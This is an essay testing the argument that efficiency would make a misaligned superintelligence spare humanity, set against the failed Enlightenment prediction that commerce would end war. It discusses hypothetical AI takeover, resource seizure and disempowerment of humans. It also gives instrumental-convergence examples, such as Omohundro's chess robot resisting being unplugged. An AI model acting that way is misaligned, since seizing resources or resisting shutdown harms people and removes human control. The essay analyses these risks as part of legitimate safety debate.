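# Does efficiency imply benevolence? Lessons from the failed prediction that commerce would end war

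## The argument that a rational optimizer would not destroy

A recurring argument in debates about AI risk, the argument from efficiency, holds that a sufficiently rational AI would leave humanity unharmed, even if it cared nothing for people, because destroying them would waste effort and resources. It answers the common fear that an AI would kill or dispossess people to reach goals of its own. The older prediction that commerce would end war grew out of the Enlightenment thesis of doux commerce ("gentle commerce"). It is a fair test of the newer argument because it too inferred peace from the losses war causes. Historians and statisticians can also check how that prediction turned out, which nobody can yet do for predictions about a machine far more capable than its makers.

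In this debate, an optimizer is an agent that chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best. The goal can be anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ, slightly or completely, from what its makers or users want. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost every task. The efficiency argument is hardest to defend when a superintelligent optimizer is badly misaligned and nobody can switch it off.

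### The four premises

The argument usually turns up in pieces, in forum threads, interviews and the odd economics paper. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Destroying people and what they have built is wasteful by the optimizer's own standard.
2. An agent that sees that a conflict is wasteful will avoid it.
3. People are worth more to the optimizer as partners than as raw material or obstacles.
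4. The resulting restraint will last, and it is good enough to count as benevolence.

Premise 1 rests on the fact that fighting uses up resources that could have gone to something else and destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that most conflicts never become wars, in large part because of these losses. The premise does not require the AI to be kind. An AI that wants paperclips still needs steel and electricity, and it will make more paperclips if it uses fewer resources to get them. Thompson (2026) suggests in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that agents with very different goals would all pick up the habit of "economizing", along with those of acquiring resources and staying in existence.

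Defenders of premise 2 have to explain why agents with clashing goals would not fight anyway. The essay *Freeing Thucydides* argues that even agents whose goals exclude each other entirely would prefer a weighted lottery to a destructive fight. If each side has an even chance of winning a war for some prize, they can toss a coin for it instead, which gives each the same chance without the losses of war. The essay allows one exception, for agents that value each other's losses as ends in themselves, since they no longer count the destruction as a loss.

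Premise 3 rests on the gains from trade, since an AI can buy the property, knowledge and goods it needs from people. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a legal proposal to protect people by giving AI systems certain rights, discusses whether such systems would have a lasting interest in trading with humans. It says this depends on whether humans remain better than the machines at producing something, or can at least produce it while giving up less. So whether premise 3 holds depends on future prices and productivity, not only on whether the AI is rational.

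Premise 4 has the least argument behind it. Some defenders suggest that AIs would uphold property rights out of self-interest, because each generation of AI will face a better successor and may not want to set a precedent that the more capable can rob the less capable. This is a reason to expect restraint to last a while, but it does not show that the restraint is benevolent, and most of the argument's serious defenders do not claim that it is.

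### Who makes the argument, and how far each goes

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, made this argument over two days in April 2024 in response to Chris Leong's forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). The post shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because doing so is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals. Barnett replied that this reasoning proves too much, since it would also apply to people. Large countries have different goals from their neighbours, but they mostly do not try to conquer the world. Groups of people who together hold more than 99 percent of all wealth could in principle seize the rest, and they do not try either.

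Barnett's explanation is that war between rational parties is "usually costlier, riskier, and more wasteful than trade", provided that they have adequate information and can communicate and negotiate successfully. This doesn't depend on shared values. A simple economic model treats each person as wholly misaligned with random strangers, yet it does not predict war as the normal state of affairs. Barnett asked readers to imagine genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, that had grown much smarter than everyone else. In his experience, most people expect such beings to trade and compromise with ordinary humans, and he asked why they should expect otherwise of AI.

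The provisos matter because parties that can negotiate successfully have already overcome most of the obstacles to peace. Where the claim is safest, it therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took the other side of the exchange, granted that the simplest model predicts a settlement, but added that economists do not agree on why human wars happen and that many small departures from the model do predict war. Dung responded with a different comparison, to a single, fully coordinated human agent with no concern for anyone else's freedom or welfare and enough power to act on that indifference. Such a person would plausibly try to take control of humanity. Dung conceded that the outcome becomes hard to predict if the agent is not fully coordinated or not totally misaligned.

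Barnett also doubts that any single AI will ever be in that position, because the power needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology, just as a gun gives its owner little advantage where everyone else has one. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, he expects unaligned AIs to press for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property inside existing institutions. In the exchange with Dai, he accepted that a war with AIs is plausible, with a chance of perhaps more than 10 percent, and denied only that it is the default. He later told a critic that, if transformative AI arrives this century, he puts the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5 percent. He listed long-distance trade among the possible reasons why the present is more peaceful than the distant past, but he put little confidence in any of them.

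Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, has offered a shorter version in a few tweets. The world already contains enormous differences in power, and the powerful mostly trade with the weak instead of destroying them and taking what they have. Jones treats this as evidence that superintelligence need not mean doom. The evidence has the merit of being about real agents, but it comes from an economy in which most of what is worth having comes from human work and skill, which are hard to seize. An invader who drives out or kills a population loses the most productive thing in the country. Today's record cannot show whether the pattern would survive a technology that makes human labour cheap.

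Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, grants the other side more than Barnett or Jones does. He assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight, seeks resources and is stronger than any government. He argues that self-interest would still temper its predation under a fairly wide range of conditions, for instance when it profits from what people will continue to produce. He concludes only that catastrophe is "not a foregone conclusion". In several of his cases the AI takes from people without paying them, and he accepts that his reasoning would fit an AI that enslaves humanity but keeps people healthy enough to work.

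Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, makes the boldest version of the argument. He told Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity* that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition. He reasons that the universe tends towards disorder, that the role of intelligence is to restore order, and that the most intelligent agents do this most efficiently, without wasting resources or lives. He pictures a general who orders an AI army to kill a million people, and an AI that finds the order stupid because it could settle the dispute with the enemy's AI in a microsecond. In The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he said that handing over fully to AI will be "our salvation", after a decade or more of misery that humans bring on themselves.

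Gawdat hedges, saying that anyone who claims to know the future is too arrogant, but his argument is also inconsistent. Earlier in the Digital Disruption interview he called intelligence a force "without polarity", neither good nor bad in itself, which is hard to reconcile with altruism by definition. The step from efficiency to sparing lives works only if the AI already counts lives among the things it would rather not waste. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not guarantee this. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the ethical objections and the claim that a really capable AI would not make dumb mistakes among the technical ones. Gawdat's version treats killing people as a dumb mistake, which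 it would be only for an agent with the right goals.

### Two meanings of efficiency

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the two meanings of "efficiency". In the goal-relative sense, an agent is efficient if it gets the most of what it values from the resources it has. A paperclip maximizer that melts down a city for its steel is efficient in this sense, as long as the steel is worth more to it than the effort of getting it and more than anything the city would otherwise have supplied.

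Economists who call war inefficient usually mean that it is Pareto-inefficient, which is to say that all the parties prefer some other available outcome. Clifton defines costly conflict this way in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can stand in for human workers across most of the economy.) Clifton also separates conflict that is costly by the AI's standards from conflict that is costly by ours. The melted city is a catastrophe by our standards but may be a good outcome by the AI's.

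Even when war is Pareto-inefficient, the peace that improves on it may be very poor for one side. Suppose two parties dispute 100 units of some resource, and a war would use up 20 of them. However the parties would end up dividing the remaining 80, some division of the original 100 would leave both better off. Now suppose that one party is certain to win and that its victory would use up only one unit of its gains. War is still Pareto-inefficient, but the stronger party can get 99 units by force, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less, and the weaker party can keep at most 1.

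Barnett and Goldstein disagree about whether economic models of war apply when one side is much more powerful. Barnett holds that the models are robust to differences in power. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power widens, and strategic models don't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills. Barnett has a point formally, since some settlement is better for both sides as long as the stronger side would lose anything by fighting. But Goldstein's restriction matters more in practice, because the stronger side will concede little to avoid a fight in which it would lose little. For AIs with roughly human-level power, where he thinks the models do apply, Goldstein concludes that war with humans is relatively likely.

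Premise 1 uses "waste" in the goal-relative sense. Premise 2 requires more than that whenever the other side can fight back, because an agent chooses only its own actions, while the outcome depends on what everyone does. Two optimizers can each make the best choice available and still reach an outcome that neither wants. Clifton lists several causes, including hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce.

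### Benevolence, restraint and indifference

The word "safe" can cover very different relations between the strong and the weak, as a farm shows. A farmer keeps an old dog that no longer works, and pays the vet to make its last years comfortable, because the dog's comfort matters to the farmer. This is benevolence, which means valuing the welfare of others for its own sake. The same farmer feeds and shelters a dairy cow for as long as the milk covers the cost, then sends her to slaughter. This is restraint, which means refraining from harm because it currently brings no net gain. The farmer also ploughs through a field mouse's nest, with nothing against mice and no thought of this one. This is indifference, which means giving the welfare of others no weight, for or against.

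The farmer may feed the dog and the cow equally well for a month, but if milk prices fall, he has less reason to keep feeding the cow. In this example he values neither the cow nor the mouse for its own sake, and becoming better at farming does not change that. With more accurate accounts, he notices sooner when the cow costs more than she earns, and with a bigger plough, he destroys more nests. The cow is safer than the mouse only because harming her would cost him money. If a superintelligence gave human welfare no weight, premise 3 would determine whether people were in the cow's position or the mouse's.

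In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect humanity to meet the mouse's fate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, describe the book's thesis as the prediction that powerful AIs with alien preferences will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They reject this thesis for lack of evidence, and argue that the bad behaviour of existing models looks human rather than alien. If they are right, AIs may care about people to some degree, as people do about strangers, and the case for safety would no longer rest on efficiency alone. But their objection does not settle what an AI with alien preferences would do, which the efficiency argument has to address.

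How much restraint is "good enough" also depends on who is judging. In the 2024 exchange, Barnett called a future acceptable, and more or less the default, if humans receive less than 1 percent of world income but live well and are generally treated well. He distinguished this from a future of permanent poverty and oppression. A small share of an enormous economy could keep everyone comfortable if people could hold on to it, but Dai doubted that they could. He asked how humans who agreed to peace would know that the AIs would not dispossess them later, after growing even stronger. He expected that people would by then consume far more than they produced, and he compared them to landlords after a communist takeover.

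## The prediction that commerce would end war, and 1914

The efficiency argument is that self-interest will restrain an agent that has no goodwill. From the mid-eighteenth century, European writers expected the same of kings and governments, whose goodwill they did not count on either. They had several reasons, which later accounts tend to treat as one. Trade might soften people's manners, limit what rulers could do, or give both sides in a quarrel something to lose. A modern economy might also contain little that a conquering army could carry off. The First World War is much stronger evidence against some of these ideas than others.

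### How trade could lead to peace

Doux commerce, or "gentle commerce", takes its name from the idea that trade softens manners. The French jurist Montesquieu, in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), called it almost a general rule that commerce and gentle customs occur in the same places. He argued that merchants spread knowledge of how other nations live, and that people who can compare customs give up some of their prejudices. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), considered such effects more important than the economic ones. He thought commerce had replaced war as the main source of contact between people unlike each other.

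This mechanism works by changing what people value, so it comes closer to benevolence than the others. But Montesquieu did not claim that commerce makes people benevolent. He wrote that commerce unites nations without uniting individuals in the same way, and that in thoroughly commercial countries people do even the smallest kindnesses for money. In his view, trade gives people an exact sense of justice, which rules out banditry but also discourages them from giving up their own interests for someone else's. He added that hospitality is rare among trading peoples and common among bandits.

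Montesquieu argued that rulers became more restrained once wealth could be moved out of their reach. Medieval kings robbed Jewish merchants and lenders more or less at will. King John of England had one man's teeth pulled out, one a day, until he paid ten thousand marks of silver on the eighth day. According to Montesquieu, Jews then invented the letter of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another place, which let the rich move their fortunes abroad secretly. Princes who seized property could now expect owners to move the rest of it abroad. What had once been a political masterstroke was now imprudent, and Europe was beginning to be "cured of Machiavelism". Montesquieu thought people were fortunate to be in a situation where their passions prompt them to be wicked but their interests require them to be humane.

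The economist Albert Hirschman put that last remark at the front of *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), his history of the idea. Hirschman wanted to explain why anyone had expected greed to improve politics. Seventeenth-century moralists had largely given up on controlling the powerful through reason and preaching. Some proposed setting one passion against another, and the love of gain, more respectably called "interest", seemed the best candidate because it was steady and calculating. Bruni (2025) illustrates the contrast with duelling. A man who puts an infinite value on his honour will risk death over an insult, which makes him harder to predict and usually more dangerous than a man who is counting his money.

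In her dictionary article on Montesquieu's view of commerce, the philosopher Céline Spector stresses that princes act with moderation because of a fortunate arrangement of circumstances, not moral intention. She adds that Montesquieu thought commerce could keep a moderate state from sliding into despotism but could not turn a despotic state into a moderate one. In his view, Russia wanted to escape despotism but could not because its laws were incompatible with the free exchange of money that commerce needs. Commerce restrains a ruler only if the owners of wealth can punish him by moving it out of his reach.

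The claim that war interrupts profitable exchange is simpler, and it is closest to the arguments people now make about AI. Montesquieu wrote that if one nation has an interest in buying, the other has an interest in selling, so both depend on the trade. Economists would say that war has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up. The pamphleteer Thomas Paine, in *Rights of Man, Part 2* (1792), compared commerce to blood, which can't be drawn from one part of the body without reducing the whole circulation. He argued that if England could destroy every other nation's commerce, it would ruin its own, because it would have no one left to sell to. Paine said he relied on people's interests to improve their condition.

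Immanuel Kant was the most explicit that peace did not require goodwill. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he held that the problem of organizing a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". Between states, he expected the power of money to make governments promote peace "without any moral urge". The line about devils comes close to the efficiency argument, but Kant's devils keep order because a good constitution makes them check one another and submit to coercion, even though each secretly wants to exempt himself from the laws. This would not work if one devil were far stronger than all the rest.

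The last mechanism concerns what the victor gains. In *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns* (1819), the Swiss-French politician Benjamin Constant argued that a successful war had brought the ancients slaves, tribute and land, but that for modern nations even a successful war "costs infallibly more than it is worth". He gave this point only a few lines, but ninety years later the newspaper manager Norman Angell made the same argument in a bestseller.

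### Norman Angell and the futility of conquest

Norman Angell was the pen name of Ralph Norman Lane, who ran production for the continental edition of the *Daily Mail*. In 1909 he published a pamphlet at his own expense, and the following year he expanded it into a book. The book sold two million copies in twenty-five translations, according to McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace*.

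In *The Great Illusion*, Angell argued that a conqueror gains no wealth whether he confiscates property or respects it. Wealth in a modern economy consists largely of credit and contracts. If the conqueror confiscates it, credit collapses, and because finance is international, the collapse spreads to his own country. If he respects property, the wealth stays with its owners. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell wrote, no individual German gained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. A nation's citizens gain no more from a new province than Londoners would if the City of London annexed the county of Hertford.

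Angell's evidence included bond prices. Belgian government bonds paying 3 percent traded at 96 and German ones at 82, while Norwegian bonds paying 3.5 percent traded at 102 and Russian ones at 81. A higher price for the same interest means that lenders regard the borrower as safer, so investors trusted small states with weak armies more than they trusted great powers. This supports the claim that a country can be rich without being strong, but it is weaker evidence that such a country is safe from attack. Belgium relied on a treaty in which the great powers guaranteed its neutrality, and Germany invaded it in August 1914.

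The historian Martin Ceadel, in *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015), separates two arguments that Angell conflated. The first is that if Germany looted the Bank of England, the financial system would collapse and Germany would lose far more than the gold was worth. The second is that wealth belongs to individuals, not territories, so a country gains nothing by acquiring land. The second argument also implies, as Angell later sometimes admitted, that a country would lose nothing by giving up land and would have no economic reason to defend it. Yet to please conservative supporters, he promised not to cut Britain's defence budget "by a single sovereign" until everyone accepted his thesis.

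### Who predicted the end of war

Angell's preface to the 1913 edition states that his argument is "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", yet many people remember him as the man who said that a great war could not happen. He had already had to defend himself on this point in 1912. When the Balkan states attacked Ottoman Turkey that year, Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, mocked those who had assured the public that the danger of war was an illusion, and the *Review of Reviews* published an article on "The Debacle of Norman Angell". Angell replied that the illusion was the belief that war brings benefits, not the belief that war was likely. The Spectator (1933) was still correcting the mistake, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* did so again a century after the First World War.

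Despite his denial, Angell did think that war would fade out once nations understood that it does not pay, as religious persecution had faded in Europe. He wrote that war was likely or unlikely depending on whether the parties were guided by wisdom or folly. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said in 1910 that Angell's thesis might be true but would not affect what nations do until they were convinced of it. So Angell predicted peace only if nations came to accept his argument. A version of the argument applied to AI can look stronger than the original, because a superintelligent optimizer would presumably recognize that a war was wasteful without needing to be persuaded.

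The earlier writers differed in how strongly they predicted peace. Montesquieu said only that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace, and Spector reads him as treating commercial harmony as a desirable goal that states would not reach because they wish to dominate. Paine thought that commerce would "extirpate the system of war", but only if governments let it grow to its full extent, which none had done. Kant wrote that the spirit of commerce is incompatible with war and sooner or later prevails in every state. He added that this guarantee is not certain enough to predict the future from, but is enough to make working for peace a duty.

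Richard Cobden, the manufacturer who led the campaign against Britain's tariffs on grain, said in a speech in Manchester in January 1846 that free trade would act on the moral world as gravity acts on the universe, drawing people together in eternal peace. But he thought the end of great armies and empires was perhaps a thousand years away. In a later passage reprinted in *A Cobden Digest on Free Trade*, he boasted that Britain had thrown away "the sceptre of force" and that its commerce had grown more in fourteen years than in the thousand years before. The growth was real, but during roughly the same years Britain fought wars in the Crimea, India and China.

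That leaves Constant and Mill, who made the strong claim about their own time. In 1814 Constant called any government that pushed a European people into conquest guilty of a "gross and deadly anachronism". In 1819 he told his audience that an age must come in which commerce replaces war, and that "we have reached this age". Mill wrote in 1848 that commerce was "rapidly rendering war obsolete" and that growing trade was the principal guarantee of the world's peace. A general European war could refute these predictions most directly.

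### Objections from before the war

Critics challenged the prediction long before 1914. In 1768 the Neapolitan economist Antonio Genovesi wrote, in a commentary on Montesquieu's book, that trade is "a great source of war" because it is jealous, "and jealousy arms men". As Bruni explains, Genovesi valued trade as a form of mutual assistance, but he saw that strong countries use it to increase their power over others. Montesquieu had noticed the same jealousy in England. He wrote that a trading nation has countless small interests that others can offend, and that England would be more distressed by other countries' prosperity than pleased by its own. Such a country falls under the exception that *Freeing Thucydides* makes for agents that value each other's losses.

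Adam Smith raised a different problem, one that does not depend on jealousy. *Do Not Take Peace for Granted* (Paganelli and Schumacher, 2019) reconstructs his reasoning from *The Wealth of Nations* and his lectures. In a farming society most of the men have to fight, and they must be home for the harvest, so wars are short. A commercial society can pay a small professional army to fight all year while everyone else keeps working. The army costs more in absolute terms, but war takes up a smaller share of what the society can produce.

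Governments hid the cost of war by borrowing. Smith estimated that war multiplied a commercial state's spending by three or four, and taxes on that scale would quickly have turned people against the fighting. He remarked that people who lived far from the battlefield enjoyed reading about their fleets and armies in the newspapers, and were often disappointed when peace ended the entertainment. Meanwhile, merchants pressed for wars that would win or protect their monopolies. Smith still believed that commerce ought to be a bond of friendship between nations, but he wrote that in practice it had become "the most fertile source of discord and animosity".

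Credit could therefore discourage war or help governments fight it. Constant welcomed it because it made governments depend on lenders, who could refuse them. Kant called it the ingenious invention of a commercial people, but he thought it dangerous because it provided a war fund larger than the treasuries of all other states, and he wanted a treaty to forbid it. The two views are compatible, since lenders restrain a government only when they dislike what it is doing or doubt that it will repay. If they expect it to win or share its cause, credit lets it fight for much longer. More generally, growth through trade gives a country more to lose in a war, but also more resources to fight one.

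A harder objection is that this trade was not gentle to people outside Europe. A few pages after declaring Europe cured of Machiavellism, Montesquieu observes that navigation to Africa became necessary "to furnish us with men to labour in the mines" and fields of America. He attacks slavery elsewhere in the work, but here he treats it as one branch of commerce among others. The same chapter describes Portuguese traders operating in the Indies by right of conquest, and European states giving companies of merchants "a kind of sovereignty" over distant countries. The Fraser Institute's *Montesquieu on Commerce*, a sympathetic account, says that commerce taught European states moderation at home and among themselves, but that their behaviour in Africa and the New World "was another matter". Hirschman found it strange that people spoke of gentle commerce when the slave trade was at its height.

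Constant's lecture contains an explanation, although he did not use it for this purpose. He described commerce as a way to get by agreement what one can no longer hope to get by violence. "A man who was always the stronger would never conceive the idea of commerce," he wrote. People turn to trade after learning from experience that force meets resistance and sometimes fails. On this account, the peaceful effects of trade depend on a rough balance of strength, and European states were much more evenly matched with one another than with the peoples they colonized. A superintelligence that nobody could resist would be in nearly the same position as Constant's man who is always the stronger.

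### What the belligerents had to lose

The great powers that went to war in August 1914 were among one another's best customers. John Maynard Keynes listed their trade ties in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). Germany was Russia's best customer, Britain's second-best after India, and France's third-best. Britain bought more from Germany than from any other country except the United States. In 1913 it took about 14 percent of Germany's exports, more than any other country did. Russia depended on Germany even more, buying nearly half of its imports there and sending it about 30 percent of its exports.

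Although these shares of trade are high, the goods Germany sold to Britain came to only roughly 3 percent of German national income. Losing those sales would hurt particular ports and industries badly, but a government that believed its survival or its standing as a great power was at stake could still accept the loss, especially if it expected a short war.

Financial markets reacted much as Angell would have expected. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, and on 1 August the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 10 percent. But he had not allowed for how far governments could suspend the ordinary rules. They postponed debt payments, printed new notes and borrowed from their own citizens. Angell had imagined a German general in London whose bank balance in Berlin vanishes, but the Spectator recalled that balances did not disappear, at least at first, and that Britain seemed as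 prosperous as ever during four years of fighting. On 1 July, three days after the assassination in Sarajevo, the British general Sir Edmund Barrow had published *The Fallacies of 'The Great Illusion'* (1914), which questioned whether military power had become futile. Angell spent the days before Britain entered the war campaigning for British neutrality.

### Four explanations of the war

Scholars still disagree about what 1914 means for the theory. In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the liberal view by pointing to where the war began. The powers with the closest economic ties had been through several earlier crises without fighting each other. The 1914 crisis started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were much less integrated into the European economy, and alliances then drew in the others. Angell had made a similar point about the Balkan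 War, which broke out in a region that had never developed the contacts that bound the rest of Europe.

This defence explains how the war started better than how it spread. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914, though the two countries had traded about as much with each other in 1913 as Germany and Britain had. Trade can keep the peace between great powers only if it matters more to them than their allies' quarrels, and in this case it did not.

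Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) focuses on the trade a state expects rather than the trade it has. A country that depends on foreign markets and raw materials has good reason to keep the peace while it expects access to continue. If it expects others to shut it out, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight while it still can. Copeland argues that the First World War was partly a preventive war, because German leaders feared exclusion from their rivals' empires as well as Russia's growing strength. His theory can explain why war broke out at a time of record trade, but it is harder to establish how much commercial fears mattered in July 1914, because the decision-makers spent most of the crisis discussing armies and alliances.

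In *The Tragedy of Liberalism* (2005), David Rowe accepts that trade restrains governments but argues that this restraint helped to cause the war. In his account, globalization made military power more expensive, partly because prosperous workers cost more to recruit. Governments therefore found it harder to build the forces that would have deterred their rivals. Rivals had less to fear from a state they knew to be restrained, so the balance that had kept the peace became less stable.

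In *Commerce and Conflict* (2017), Joanne Gowa and Raymond Hicks question how much a country loses when war cuts off its trade with the enemy. It can replace much of that trade by buying and selling elsewhere, and some goods still reach the enemy through neutral countries. Germany kept importing through the Netherlands and Scandinavia until the British blockade tightened. If governments could count on such substitutes, the trade figures for 1913 overstate the losses they expected. This is consistent with the idea that large losses deter war, but it implies that even very heavy trade may not produce large enough losses.

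### Which ideas survived

The strong claim, that commerce would end war, was wrong. Commerce had not made war obsolete by 1819 or 1848, and Mill was wrong that it guaranteed peace, since war came in 1914 after two more generations of growing trade. The war also counted against the idea that commerce softens manners. Europeans knew more about one another's customs than ever before, yet large crowds in several capitals welcomed the war. Trade may have made some people gentler, but not enough to stop their governments from fighting or to stop many of them from volunteering.

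Mobile wealth restrained governments less than Montesquieu and Constant had hoped, because governments could stop it from leaving. They shut the exchanges, stopped paying out gold and made trade with the enemy a crime. Mobile wealth may still deter a prince from robbing his own merchants in peacetime, which was Montesquieu's original example. But it did not stop a modern state from going to war when most of its citizens supported the war and lent the state money to fight it.

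Profitable trade between the enemies collapsed during the First World War, as predicted. The mistake was to assume that the prospect of such a large loss would be enough to prevent war. A single war also cannot show whether trade had made war less likely, which would require comparing many pairs of countries over many years. The outcome was consistent with Angell's claim that conquest does not pay, since Britain and France won but ended the war deep in debt. But a four-year stalemate between equals is weak evidence of what a quick conquest of a weak country would yield.

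Defenders of the efficiency argument can reply that the statesmen of 1914 were not optimizers. They cared about honour, misjudged one another and expected a short war, and a more rational agent would have done better. This is a good reply if folly caused the war, and Angell would have agreed with it. But Copeland and Rowe describe governments that better calculation would not have stopped. These governments could count their losses correctly and still have reason to fight, either because waiting looked worse or because the other side looked too weak to deter them.

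## Whether destruction is wasteful depends on the goal

The governments that went to war in 1914 misjudged how much they would lose, but they broadly agreed that dead soldiers, ruined harbours and lost customers were losses. The first premise of the efficiency argument is that destroying people and what they have built is wasteful by the optimizer's own standard. That premise holds only if a superintelligence also counts at least some of these things as losses.

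Destruction is wasteful only relative to a goal, so a paperclip maximizer could melt down a city without wasting anything by its own standard. For an optimizer that gives people no weight, their deaths would be a loss only if those people had been useful to its goal.

Suppose an optimizer could gain V by using some resource itself. It would lose C in seizing the resource, including whatever it spent overcoming resistance. If people kept the resource, they would supply the optimizer with goods and services worth S. All three are measured in whatever the optimizer wants, such as paperclips. The optimizer gains more by taking the resource whenever V − C is greater than S. This comparison doesn't include the resource's value to the people who live on it. To defend the premise without assuming that the optimizer cares about people, one would have to show that it would lose a lot by seizing things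 from them or that they have a lot to offer it.

### Intelligence and final goals

High intelligence does not guarantee that an agent will value people, according to the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

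He mainly argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. The skills that help an agent cure a disease, such as modelling the world and comparing possible actions, would also help it count the grains of sand on a beach. He suggests that people find this hard to accept because they have only dealt with human minds, which are much alike. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. An alien that had evolved would probably at least want to avoid injury or protect its offspring, but an AI might not want even those things.

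Bostrom draws some support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn everything about human suffering and still not be moved to act. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an AI might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without forming such beliefs.

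If the thesis is correct, a more intelligent optimizer will estimate V, C and S more accurately, but it will not necessarily add human welfare to the comparison. But the thesis is about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals AI systems are likely to have.

### Why an efficient agent may take from people

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in a March 2008 conference talk, and he published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His example is a robot that wants only to play chess. It will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play without power. It will also want more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

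The later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes efficiency as a drive in its own right. An agent spends resources on an improvement once and benefits from it for the rest of its existence, so it will want to make improvements early. It will try to use every joule and every atom to further its goal. It will also shift resources among its parts until an extra unit would further that goal equally in each. For example, the chess robot will give another kilowatt to its search for moves if the power would help more there than in its memory.

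Omohundro applies this rule to the parts of a single machine, but it also applies to the world outside. A field of wheat that feeds a village doesn't help the robot play chess. If the robot could cover the field with solar panels, and the villagers could neither stop it nor offer it anything better, leaving the wheat alone would be inefficient. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others have. An agent with no other values would choose among them by comparing the resources each would use with the resources it would bring in.

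An efficient agent needs less to do the same job, which can take some pressure off people, but only if the agent stops when the job is done. If it always wants more chess, better technology makes the field more valuable to it, because each square metre of solar panels supports more computation. Better technology probably also makes the field easier to seize.

Even a modest goal may not have a natural stopping point. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI will continue as long as it has no better use for the resources. He accepts that other agents might limit their expansion. Expansion may take too many resources for an agent without advanced technology, and rivals may already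 own whatever is within reach.

Neither writer treats efficiency as a safeguard. Omohundro compares the chess robot to a paranoid human sociopath and recommends cooperative goals together with laws and enforcement. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Its makers might set things up so that it calculates the most digits by promoting human welfare, but its restraint would end as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity.

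Some people hope for an AI goal that would always make humans useful. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI that valued simple explanations would love humans because they are good at finding them. Elon Musk's company xAI has hoped for something similar from an AI that cares about truth and curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares test this reasoning on an AI that values symmetry in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans are symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that make symmetrical objects faster than humans do.

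Even if the AI needed humans in particular, it could clone the most symmetrical ones and store them using few resources. Egg farmers keep very large numbers of chickens, but they also breed them to lay faster and crowd them together to save money. An optimizer that finds people useful has a reason to preserve whatever makes them useful, but not necessarily their freedom or even the people now alive.

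### The sunlight example

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible also argue that superintelligences would have no need for Earth because the solar system is enormous. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, responds by calculating what a superintelligence would give up by sparing the planet. He imagines one that encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures all the Sun's light. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap in the shell.

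Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Its radius R is about 6,400 kilometres, so it intercepts the light that falls on a disc of area πR². At Earth's distance d of about 150 million kilometres, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth's share is R²/4d². Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of the businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

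Rich people do give money away, which can make the comparison look unfair. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but that whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault gave away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend money on. An optimizer that gives people no weight has no reason to use sunlight for them rather than for anything else.

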